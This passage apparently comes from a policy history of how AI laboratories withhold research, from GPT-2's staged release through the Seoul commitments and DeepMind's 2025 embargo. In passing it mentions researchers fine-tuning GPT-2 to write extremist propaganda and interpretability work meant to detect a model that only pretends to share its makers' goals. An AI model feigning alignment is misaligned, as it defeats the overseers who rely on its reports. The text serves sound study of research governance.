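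The reply therefore seriously limits the index, particularly because judges usually defer to agencies on national security. Official statements can defeat the reply. In *ACLU v. CIA* (2013), the appeals court refused to let the CIA deny knowledge of any records about drone strikes after the President and other officials had discussed the strikes in public. The ruling did not require the CIA to release the records, and courts later allowed it to withhold them.

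### When the author is also the judge

In the cryptography and flu cases, the people who asked for secrecy had not written the papers. The NSA had nothing to gain from hiding a mathematician's failed experiment, and the authors wanted to publish. An AI company, however, employs the authors, owns the results and may lose money if an unflattering one appears. The NSA's low rate of objections is some evidence that a competent reviewer with a real security interest can leave most research alone, but it is not evidence of how often a company would restrict its own work. Wallerstein also cautioned that cryptography was unusual, with a few dozen researchers, few troublesome papers and a reviewing agency that used the science every day.

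Freedom-of-information cases are closer to a company's position because the agency judges its own files. They also have the strictest rules. The agency must justify each refusal, and a requester can ask a judge to order release. A publication pledge normally gives outsiders no right to request information and no judge to appeal to. The review boards proposed for AI laboratories in 2026 would only partly fill that gap.

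Several decisions to withhold information did not last once someone contested them. The flu board changed its advice in under four months. In January 1987 the Patent Office, at the Army's request, ordered three Israeli scientists to keep secret a way of proving one's identity without revealing a password. They had already lectured on it in Israel, Europe and the United States. According to Landau, the Army's evaluators did not know about the lectures or that the inventors were foreigners. The office rescinded the order within two days of calls to the NSA from computer scientists and a reporter. These cases are not typical, because disputes leave better records than quiet compliance. The Patent Office was issuing about 350 new secrecy orders a year and receiving about fifty petitions for relief.

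People can contest a restriction only if they know about it and are free to complain. When the Patent Office silenced Davida, the chancellor of his university protested and newspapers covered the story. A researcher at an AI company also knows when her paper is held back, but she has usually signed a confidentiality agreement, and her employer, unlike Davida's university, is the one withholding the paper.

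## 2018 to 2022: hazard becomes a reason to withhold AI research

Officials and their advisers had asked the cryptographers and the flu researchers to hold back their work. From 2018, a few AI organisations began to restrict the release of their own work, usually saying that it might be hazardous.

### The Charter's sentence on publishing

In its 2018 Charter, which guides its work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI said that it published most of its AI research at the time. It expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while making it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards.

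OpenAI's 2018 Charter says the company expects safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. The Charter uses "commit" elsewhere, but this is only a prediction, so OpenAI would not have broken its word by stopping publication the next year or by publishing everything for a decade. The Charter does not define these concerns or specify how much harm would justify withholding research, who would decide, whether OpenAI would have to give notice, or when it would review the decision. It does not list commercial secrecy as a reason to publish less. OpenAI added competition as a reason in its 2023 report on GPT-4.

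The part about safety research is also loose. OpenAI forecast that sharing such research would become more important, but did not quite forecast that it would share more. Sharing need not be public either, since a laboratory can share a paper with only three partners.

Earlier in the Charter, OpenAI makes a firmer promise to do the necessary safety research and to drive its "broad adoption" among AI developers. This promise has no exception. Keeping it requires some disclosure, because other developers can't adopt a method they have never heard of. But the promise suits methods better than findings. If a test shows that an advertised safeguard fails, there is nothing to adopt, so OpenAI could keep the result private without breaking the promise. The Charter also has no rule for a safety method that is itself dangerous to publish.

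It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the Charter. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, listed five principles in *Our principles* (2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them includes a clause on publishing research. The closest is a promise that OpenAI will work with other companies, governments and society on new risks. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but he did not mention the Charter, so readers had to work out what had changed. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, compared the documents for Euronews and concluded that OpenAI now cared less about AGI and more about spreading its technology widely.

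OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026. Its *Public policy agenda* refers to "our mission and our principles" without specifying which principles it means. If the 2026 list of principles has replaced the Charter, the main loss for outsiders would be the commitment to share safety research, since the Charter's sentence about publishing did not bind OpenAI to anything.

### GPT-2

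OpenAI first applied the Charter's forecast to GPT-2, a language model it announced on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. On familiar subjects, the model wrote a reasonable passage about half the time.

OpenAI published a research paper on GPT-2 and a version less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) quoted the sentence on publishing from OpenAI's Charter as background to the decision. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure it was right. It knew that some researchers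 could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit who did so first and to give the field time to discuss the issue. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

OpenAI withheld mainly the model and published the paper describing it on the first day. It told readers what was missing, why, and when it would return to the question, which is far more than they learn when a laboratory shelves a paper without saying so. However, OpenAI made the decision alone and never stated how much risk would be too much.

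Over the next nine months it released the model in stages.

| 2019 | Largest model released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Research paper |
| May | 355 million | About 250,000 sample outputs per version; partners got access to the larger models |
| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Code, and a detector for GPT-2's text |

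(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

For the May release of GPT-2, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others would build something similar, what misuse it could see or infer, and how much demand there was for good uses. Four universities and institutes studied the larger models as partners. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that in Cornell University research, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples for the readers, as a propagandist would.

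Cornell researchers later asked people to rate the credibility of text from three GPT-2 models out of 10. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning compares each model only with the one already public, so several modest increases could add up to a large one without any of them seeming to justify withholding a model.

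Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested GPT-2's potential for misuse by fine-tuning it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions, and the resulting models produced propaganda for each. Outside such tests, OpenAI found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing but had not seen them do it, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

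Such misuse would have been hard to spot. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and machines wrote 100 of every 10,000 comments on a website, it would flag 95 machine comments and 495 human ones. About five in six flagged comments would then be human. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate to work.

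By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Others had released larger language models by November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release. The last three months of delay therefore did little to protect people.

### The argument over the release

Most of the critics borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in software usually warn the maker and wait before publishing. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version of GPT-2 to show that an attacker could do the same. One of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so common for software flaws. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his team published one in full, he argued that their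 danger was a reason for openness, because defenders needed to study them.

The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that the field could keep making progress only if it considered how its models might be misused. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made the case for release because few people had yet done so carefully, though its author did not claim to know the right answer.

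In early March 2019 the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits, held a dinner with OpenAI to try out a review process. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes how guests acted as an imaginary company's review panel, deciding whether to publish a breakthrough, such as a system for generating video or finding software flaws, along with its code, data and trained model. Many guests thought it easier to prevent harm when designing a project than after finishing it. They also doubted that one laboratory could do more than delay a result by a few months or years by withholding it, so they thought the value of withholding depended on what defenders could do in that time.

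Of 20 researchers surveyed afterwards, one group preferred openness in almost all cases, another favoured review before publication, and another wanted to share within trusted circles. They agreed that any restrictions should follow a common standard instead of each organisation inventing its own. Leibowicz and colleagues point out that the survey was unscientific.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral outside "staged release board" choose who gets early access to a model. Partners chosen by the developer might worry about losing access if they shared unflattering results. Staged release also works only while the developer can keep the later stages secret. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service in 2022, and the model itself leaked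 12 days later.

### When does publishing help the defenders?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether the lessons of computer security apply to AI. They argued that a publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it otherwise. It therefore most helps attackers in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves.

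Which attackers a release helps depends on what the researchers release. A trained model helps people who cannot afford to train one, code helps people who could not write it from a paper, and a new idea helps skilled teams that had not thought of it. OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to publish the GPT-2 paper but withhold the full model therefore most hindered attackers with little money or skill.

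Shevlane and Dafoe's view also counters part of the Brown students' argument. A state with its own researchers could probably have copied GPT-2, but Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to consider all potential wrongdoers, including the many who could not have copied it. They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because every researcher could use it. In their view, an author should ask which decision she would want the whole field to make.

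Publication also helps defenders only if it tells them something they would not otherwise have known, and if they have a remedy that works and that they can spread at reasonable cost. Software suits disclosure because the maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, which locksmiths called irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Some viruses have no vaccine, so publishing how to make such a virus could help attackers and give doctors almost nothing.

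Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much of AI misuse is closer to the case of locks, where weaknesses are hard to fix. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. Detection may not help much either. The team that built Grover, a model that writes fake news so that others can study it, found that once a filter had removed the articles a detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. The main defenders are often companies such as Facebook, which employ their own AI researchers and might well have found the insight without publication.

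In "The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge: Does Publishing AI Research Reduce Misuse?" (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They based this on how AI misuse works and did not measure the effects of past publications. They also left out the other benefits of science, though they noted that openness lets outsiders see what projects laboratories are pursuing and hold them to account. This omission matters a good deal for publication pledges, because accountability is much of the reason to have one.

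The framework also suggests that a single rule for all safety research would be too crude, because developers can often patch flaws in their own models, which isn't possible with pathogens.

### Was the worry about GPT-2 misplaced?

Altman wrote in 2026 that the nervousness about releasing GPT-2 was, "obviously in retrospect", misplaced. He added that it had led OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing successively stronger models so that society can adapt to each one.

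The worst misuse feared in February 2019 had not visibly occurred by November, and anyone has been able to download the full GPT-2 model since then. OpenAI had listed possible misuses and said it was unsure about them. The outcome is evidence against a forecast that misuse was likely, which OpenAI did not make. If it had put the chance of serious misuse at one in ten, it should have expected its worry to look misplaced afterward.

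Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-2 in full in February 2019. By the time it released the full model, some other groups could already make similar ones, and within a few years attackers had much better models to choose from. Anyone who used GPT-2 successfully for spam also had good reason not to disclose it.

OpenAI never stated what level of risk would justify withholding GPT-2, so it had no standard for judging whether its fear was excessive in February 2019 or whether the risk was low enough to release the full model that November. We can also learn little from the episode about graver hazards, since people can recover from a wave of spam.

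### Secrecy by default at MIRI

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for fear of malicious users. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of how to make advanced AI safe, was more worried that its research would also advance AI capabilities. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. This policy put the burden of justification on whoever wanted to publish, the reverse of the later Seoul commitments.

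In MIRI's *2018 Update*, its executive director, Nate Soares, used two examples from mathematics to explain why safety research might be hazardous to publish. Interval arithmetic computes an upper and a lower bound for each result. It makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, so a safety theory of that kind would be harmless to publish. Probability theory cannot sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought nobody could tell in advance which of the two MIRI's ideas would resemble, and that this uncertainty justified potentially very long delays in publishing them.

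He also thought secrecy made research faster. Researchers had been avoiding ideas whose side effects they had not yet considered, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Under the new policy, a researcher could share an idea with colleagues first, and MIRI would judge its safety only before releasing it more widely. He believed most of MIRI's ideas were also too unfinished to help outsiders, and writing them up took time.

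MIRI expected withholding research to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting would be harder, other scientists would offer less criticism, and donors would be less able to judge its work. In its announcement, MIRI did not say who would decide what to withhold, or promise a list of withheld results. It told the public that it would keep some results secret, but not how many or on what subjects.

MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported that its research "continued apace". In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research push it had begun in 2017, much of it covered by the policy, had largely failed. In its 2024 strategy update it turned to policy work and public outreach, although in 2018 it had explained its secrecy partly by saying that outreach was no longer its job. Outsiders could not check the early optimism or the later verdict against the research itself. They also cannot tell whether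 the policy kept a dangerous idea from spreading, or whether an outside critic would have found the flaw in the research sooner.

### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, published its internal information-hazard policy in 2022, partly so that others could hold the company to it. The policy covers only information that could speed up AI capabilities, such as code or a theory that makes training faster. It expressly excludes information that would only harm the company's reputation. It also covers the fact that Conjecture is using an already published technique, because disclosing this would draw attention to the technique.

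Conjecture classifies every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, and only named groups, such as its staff or another safety organisation, may know about a private one. Conjecture supported these limits by calculating that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

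Conjecture made it much easier to keep a project secret than to release it. Anyone can ask to start a project as secret, and the infohazard coordinator, chief executive Connor Leahy, must justify a refusal. All of a secret project's members and Leahy must agree before it becomes private. All of a private project's members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree before it becomes public. Conjecture was considering people such as Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky as the outsiders but had not yet confirmed anyone. The quarterly review covers the policy and the lists of who knows what, but does not require anyone to consider whether old secrets could now be released.

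Conjecture's policy is to fire anyone who deliberately leaks, including executives. If Leahy is the suspect, the next person in a fixed line of succession judges the case. Employees should admit that a secrecy policy exists if asked directly. Otherwise, Conjecture advises them to avoid implying that there are hazards to hide. Ideally, only people who need to know learn how many secret projects there are. A public log of withheld research would conflict with this guidance.

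Readers of the policy mostly praised it but doubted it would work smoothly. One warned that decisions by consensus would slow everything down and that outside advisers could take months to reply. He also worried that Leahy would have nobody to discuss strategy with, since no one else would know all the secrets. Another pointed out that a secret became harder to release as more people learned it, because each of them gained a veto. A third asked for a report after six months on how the policy had worked, but said Conjecture might have trouble writing one without leaking something.

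## 2023 and 2024: competition and capability join the reasons

MIRI was a nonprofit with no product to protect, so outsiders had little reason to suspect a commercial motive when it kept its research private. In March 2023, two companies that sold access to language models explained what they would keep private. OpenAI cited both competition and safety. Anthropic cited only the danger of speeding up AI, but it would judge for itself which research to withhold for that reason.

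### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a 98-page report on the model's capabilities and risks. The company left out the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power it had used, how it had assembled the training data and trained the model, and similar details, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

*Tracing the Evolution of Information Transparency for OpenAI's GPT Models* (Xu and Mustafaraj, 2024) compares what OpenAI disclosed about each model from 2018 onward. For GPT-3, OpenAI published the model's settings, the computing resources it used and test results for versions of several sizes. It withheld almost all of this for GPT-4, but its discussion of limitations grew from about a page and a half to 17 pages.

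Outsiders often need to know how a company made its model to find further faults in it. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI made this objection on the day of the release. Schmidt (2023) argued in *Calling it shut on OpenAI* that choices of training data shape a model's biases, so people who know nothing about the data can't judge where they should avoid using the model.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, ranked the two reasons for reporters, which the technical report had not done. He told Fortune that the secrecy was mainly due to competition, and that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*). He told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*).

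Schmidt suspected that OpenAI also kept its training data secret to make it harder for copyright holders to sue. When Vincent raised this, Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data. His silence is weak evidence that it could not, since a company facing possible lawsuits would avoid the question whatever the answer.

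### Why outsiders cannot check a joint reason

Suppose publishing some detail of GPT-4 would have a benefit of 4 to science and the public, and drawbacks of 6 from lost competitive advantage and 1 from added danger. OpenAI withholds the detail, but would have to publish it if only safety counted. If the drawbacks were instead 1 from competition and 6 from danger, safety alone would justify withholding it. OpenAI could explain its decision with the same sentence in both cases.

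OpenAI can answer an objection to one reason by citing the other. If a critic argues that nobody could do harm with a figure for the energy used to train GPT-4, OpenAI can reply that rivals could use it to estimate the computing power. If she shows that rivals already know a training method, OpenAI can reply that less skilled people don't. Either reply may be correct, but OpenAI did not specify which reason applied to which omission, so refuting one reason would not prove an omission unjustified. *OpenAI* (May 2024), a GPT-4 scorecard from the Stanford research centre CRFM, appeared fourteen months after the model's release. It gave no points on at least nine items, from the size of the training data to carbon emissions, and each time cited the sentence giving both reasons. OpenAI continued to withhold information about later models, and CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* (December 2025)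 still gave it zero for explaining how it acquires its data.

When a company withholds information for both competitive and safety reasons, it is also unclear when the secrecy should end. A commercial secret loses its value once rivals catch up, but a hazard can outlast the model. Until rivals catch up, the company can still show a commercial secret to people who don't compete with it.

OpenAI could fairly answer that the two reasons often coincide. If its training methods reach its rivals, it loses its lead and the whole field speeds up, which is capability spillover. A company that sincerely feared spillover would keep many of the same secrets as one that cared only about its market share. But only the first would gladly give its rivals findings that make models safer without making them more powerful.

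Competition and safety can also favour opposite decisions about publication, and OpenAI later weighed them separately. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, by then its chief scientist, published internal measurements of how well 13 of its base models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but he thought the industry's urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, used the figures to calculate that the models' prediction error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Outsiders would not have had this useful warning if OpenAI had treated every training detail as both a commercial and a safety secret.

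### The outside advisers

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to give technical details to additional third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. With those details, the advisers could have judged whether either reason for withholding them was sound. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI's reasons were good but that individual companies should not be making such decisions.

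There is no public evidence that anyone gave this advice. Xu and Mustafaraj note that OpenAI named no candidates. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's work with outsiders since GPT-4. Some organisations test models for dangerous abilities, others review OpenAI's testing methods, and individual experts try out models on tasks from their own fields. The list does not include advising OpenAI on what to publish, and OpenAI itself reviews and approves what its testers publish.

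OpenAI may have taken advice privately. The contract excerpts it released make the agreement's terms confidential, and an adviser who signed something similar might be unable to mention the work. But before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, outside reviewers spent several weeks examining how it had estimated the worst misuse. OpenAI then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. It could have done the same for a review of the omissions in the GPT-4 report.

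### Anthropic's three classes

Six days before the GPT-4 announcement, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The essay divides the company's research into three classes.

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems better at tasks in general, for example by making language models more efficient. Alignment capabilities research develops training methods that make systems more helpful, honest and harmless, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for relying less on human feedback. Alignment science tests whether those methods work and tries to understand what models are doing. It includes mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps that people can follow. Anthropic likens alignment capabilities research to a blue team that builds defences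 and alignment science to a red team that looks for holes in them.

Anthropic wrote that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research, because it does not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It made no explicit promise to publish the rest, but implied one by describing its record as "a steady stream of safety-oriented research".

How Anthropic classifies a result can therefore decide whether it is published. Suppose an Anthropic team working on RLHF finds a learning algorithm that needs half as many human judgements. The essay puts improvements to reinforcement learning algorithms under capabilities and RLHF under alignment capabilities, so the result fits both. If Anthropic files it under capabilities, it will normally stay private. If Anthropic files it under alignment capabilities, that default doesn't apply, even though rivals would learn the same thing from the paper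 under either label.

Anthropic defines the classes mostly by the purpose of the research, but spillover depends on its effects. One aim of alignment capabilities research is to make models "more helpful", which usually also makes them better products. Anthropic acknowledges that these methods are often economically valuable and that some research, such as its work on honesty, falls on the border between two classes.

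### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF shows why the aim of research is a poor guide to its effects. Developers start with a model that can continue a piece of text but does not reliably do what a user asks. They train a second model to predict how people would judge the first model's answers, then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. If people mark down dangerous or dishonest answers, the first model gives fewer of them. But people also prefer answers that solve their problem, so the same training makes the model more useful.

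OpenAI used RLHF, a technique from safety research, for both purposes at once, and it became part of the company's commercial advantage. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, told Kahn that after the initial training the company spent about six months making GPT-4 safer and easier to use. Some of the feedback came from users of ChatGPT, which RLHF had helped make popular. Kahn pointed out that this could become self-reinforcing, since a popular chatbot supplies feedback that improves the next model, and rivals with fewer users would struggle to match it.

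Anthropic argued in its essay that RLHF was nonetheless real safety research, because later work, including Constitutional AI and automated methods for finding a model's faults, would have been impossible without it. It also argued that models trained this way are more honest and easier to correct, so they can help with further safety research. Anthropic also reasoned that if aligning a model makes it more valuable, other developers have a reason to invest in alignment.

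The last argument depends on the commercial value that critics object to. If RLHF persuaded companies to spend more on alignment because it made better products, it probably also persuaded them to build and sell more powerful models. Nobody has measured either effect well, and guesses in the discussion of Christiano's essay on RLHF differed enormously.

Anthropic's defence also doesn't settle whether an exception should have applied, because RLHF can be real safety research and still have been hazardous to publish. A laboratory would have published the method under a rule based on the purpose of research, but might have delayed the paper under a rule based on likely effects. A delay would also have made outside researchers wait for the safety benefits.

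### Where the boundary slips

In an online discussion of Anthropic's essay, a reader raised two difficulties, the first about Claude itself. Anthropic had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying Claude once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. The reader pointed out that much of Claude's usefulness probably came from RLHF and related methods. Anthropic had apparently held back the product of alignment capabilities research because of its side effects, while leaving the research itself outside its rule against publishing. The reader thought the delay was right and wanted similar caution about some of the papers.

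Anthropic's conduct was arguably consistent. A working chatbot shows investors and rivals what is possible far more vividly than a paper does, and Anthropic wrote that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating advanced capabilities, even without publishing anything. On this view, the company held back whatever would speed up the field most. But deciding what would do so requires a judgement about effects, which cannot be drawn from a category defined by purpose.

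The second difficulty concerned interpretability. Researchers at Stanford had just published Hyena, a language model design meant to rival the standard one by handling much longer texts with much less computation. They used interpretability results to motivate the design and wrote that progress in mechanistic interpretability had made the work possible. Hyena was plainly capabilities research, and the reader suggested that perhaps more interpretability work should stay private.

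The example shows that research meant to explain models can help people build better ones. It is weaker evidence of how much the research helps, since an acknowledgement does not show how much longer the designers would have needed without those results. Anthropic also hopes to use interpretability research to detect a model that only pretends to share its makers' goals. If that research were withheld, outsiders couldn't check claims about whether a model is pretending, because they wouldn't know the method.

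An Anthropic researcher replied that the company does not treat any area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and sends difficult cases to a formal information-hazard review. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considers safe.

His reply largely answers the charge of inconsistency, because it means the classes are a starting point rather than a rule. It also widens the exception. The essay alone suggests that the exception covers one class of research, but by his account Anthropic could withhold work from any of the three. The company's own staff apply the test, and outsiders don't know how much risk is too much. Refusing to give details is partly justified, since a list of worrying topics could draw attention to them, but a company could describe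 how much weight it gives each side without naming a topic.

### What companies promised the White House

In July 2023, OpenAI and other leading laboratories agreed to voluntary commitments that the White House coordinated. The introduction to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* describes a duty to assess the biological, cybersecurity and societal risks of AI systems and make the results public, and states no exception. Under the more cautious numbered commitments, companies would publish a report on every significant new model, including their safety evaluations, but would include evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

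The limit applies to a small part of the promise, a parenthesis about evaluations in areas such as dangerous capabilities. The companies attached no such limit to reporting a model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, or the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A company that hid a dangerous-capability test only to protect its market share would also have trouble defending that decision as "responsible". But nobody defined the word or named anyone to judge what meets it.

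A separate commitment concerned sharing information with other companies and governments. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes it as a promise to share best practices for safety and findings about malicious users. The commitment's own wording is looser. The companies agreed to "work toward" sharing and to set up or join a forum that "can facilitate" it, so a company could join and contribute little. They also promised to advance safety research, but did not promise to publish it.

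The promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release its own strongest model without having to report on it if a rival's model was already better. The September 2023 version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* closed this gap by comparing each new model with the same company's previous best. It also added that sharing through the forum should be consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". A company helps to write its own contracts, unlike the laws that bind it, so it could agree to confidentiality terms that later prevent it from sharing.

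### The Seoul test, clause by clause

In May 2024 sixteen companies went further and agreed on a test for when they could withhold information. Paragraph VII of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* commits them to being open with the public about how they carry out the earlier paragraphs, which cover assessing risks, setting thresholds for intolerable risk, reducing risks and assigning responsibility inside the company. Because this promise concerns safety management, a company could keep all its safety research private and still satisfy it.

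The pledge calls for disclosure "except insofar as" it would do too much harm. This wording lets a company withhold only the harmful part, so one dangerous paragraph does not excuse it from publishing the rest of a document. Press coverage made the exception sound broader, and Computer Weekly reported that companies would not have to provide "any information" when the exception applied.

Suppose a company tests whether its model helps novices make a pathogen. The company should publish the level of help at which it would refuse to release the model, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from it. The same probably holds for its verdict on whether the model has reached that level. The test questions and the model's best answers could help an attacker, and most readers would gain little from seeing them, so the company could withhold them.

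The proportionality condition is ambiguous. Companies may withhold information where publishing it would increase risk "or divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate" to the benefit to society. The condition could apply to both kinds of harm or only to commercial harm, in which case any increase in risk would justify withholding. For example, a test result might give attackers a slight hint but let every regulator compare rival models. The company should publish it under the first reading and may withhold it under the second. The first reading makes more sense, because nearly any statement about a model's weaknesses increases risk a little, so the second would let companies withhold almost all such statements.

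No outside body does the weighing, so the company does it. This is awkward in the commercial case, because the company has to compare its own loss with a benefit to everyone else. It knows its loss well and has a strong incentive to overrate it. It may know little about the benefit, which depends on what regulators and other laboratories would do with the information.

A company that withholds something from the public "should still" share more detail with trusted actors, including its home government or a body that government appoints, "as appropriate". Companies are not strictly required to share anything with a government, because this clause uses "should" where the promise of public transparency uses "will". The home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which is the United States for OpenAI and China for Zhipu.ai. Other governments whose citizens use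 a model could receive the information as trusted actors, but no promise names them.

Sharing information with governments matters most before a model's release. The companies agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". At those stages, a public statement might reveal a product that rivals have not heard of. The agreement leaves open the question that Belfield (2025) addresses in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*

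Paragraph VIII has no exception. Companies must explain how outsiders such as governments, academics and the public are involved, "if at all", in assessing the risks of their models and their adherence to their own safety rules. A company that involves no outsiders must therefore disclose that. The companies also agreed to announce and explain changes to their approach, so one that became more secretive about its safety management would have to tell the public why.

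### The five questions

| Text | Grounds | Harm required | Decider | Notice | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 report, 2023 | Competition and safety, undivided | Not stated | OpenAI, with a plan for outside advice | Names the kinds of detail omitted | None |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Speeding up AI capabilities | Not stated | Anthropic | Announces the general practice, not each item | None |
| White House, 2023 | Whatever is not "responsible" to disclose | Not stated | The company | None | Promise lasts until regulation replaces it |
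| Seoul, 2024 | Added risk, sensitive commercial information | Out of proportion to the benefit to society | The company | None for each item | None |

The GPT-4 report drew the most criticism, but it gives the clearest notice of an omission, since readers learn that OpenAI is withholding the model's size. The White House and Seoul texts let a company leave out a test without disclosing that it ran one. Anthropic's later redaction rules address this gap by requiring notice. The Seoul companies did better on how much harm justifies an omission, because an outsider can argue that a particular omission is disproportionate, but only if she learns of it.

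None of the exceptions has a review date. The companies meant their White House commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but their expiry would end the promise to report without making public anything withheld under its exceptions.

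## 2025: reports of what laboratories withhold

The White House and Seoul commitments let companies withhold information without announcing it, so outsiders learn how companies use the exceptions mostly from employees or by noticing that a promised document is missing. A missing document is firmer evidence, because anyone can check whether a report was published. Employees know more, but many speak only anonymously, and the public can rarely see the papers they describe.

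### The embargo at Google DeepMind

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI that DeepMind considered "strategic" now had to wait six months before publication. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a news summary of the report, adds that authors needed several approvals before publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind stopped some papers altogether.

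The scientists described three sorts of paper that DeepMind held back, and most of the reasons they gave were competitive.

| Paper held back | Reason | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Strategic" work on generative AI | Rivals could use the ideas | Competitive |
| Comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look worse than OpenAI's GPT-4 | Harm to Gemini's reputation | Competitive |
| Work exposing weaknesses in ChatGPT | Staff: it might look hostile to OpenAI. DeepMind: companies need time to fix flaws | Disputed between reputation and security |

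In these accounts, no scientist said Google held back a paper because it might help someone make a weapon or speed up the whole field. Delaying a strategic paper would also slow the spread of capabilities, but the scientists said the aim was to protect Google's lead.

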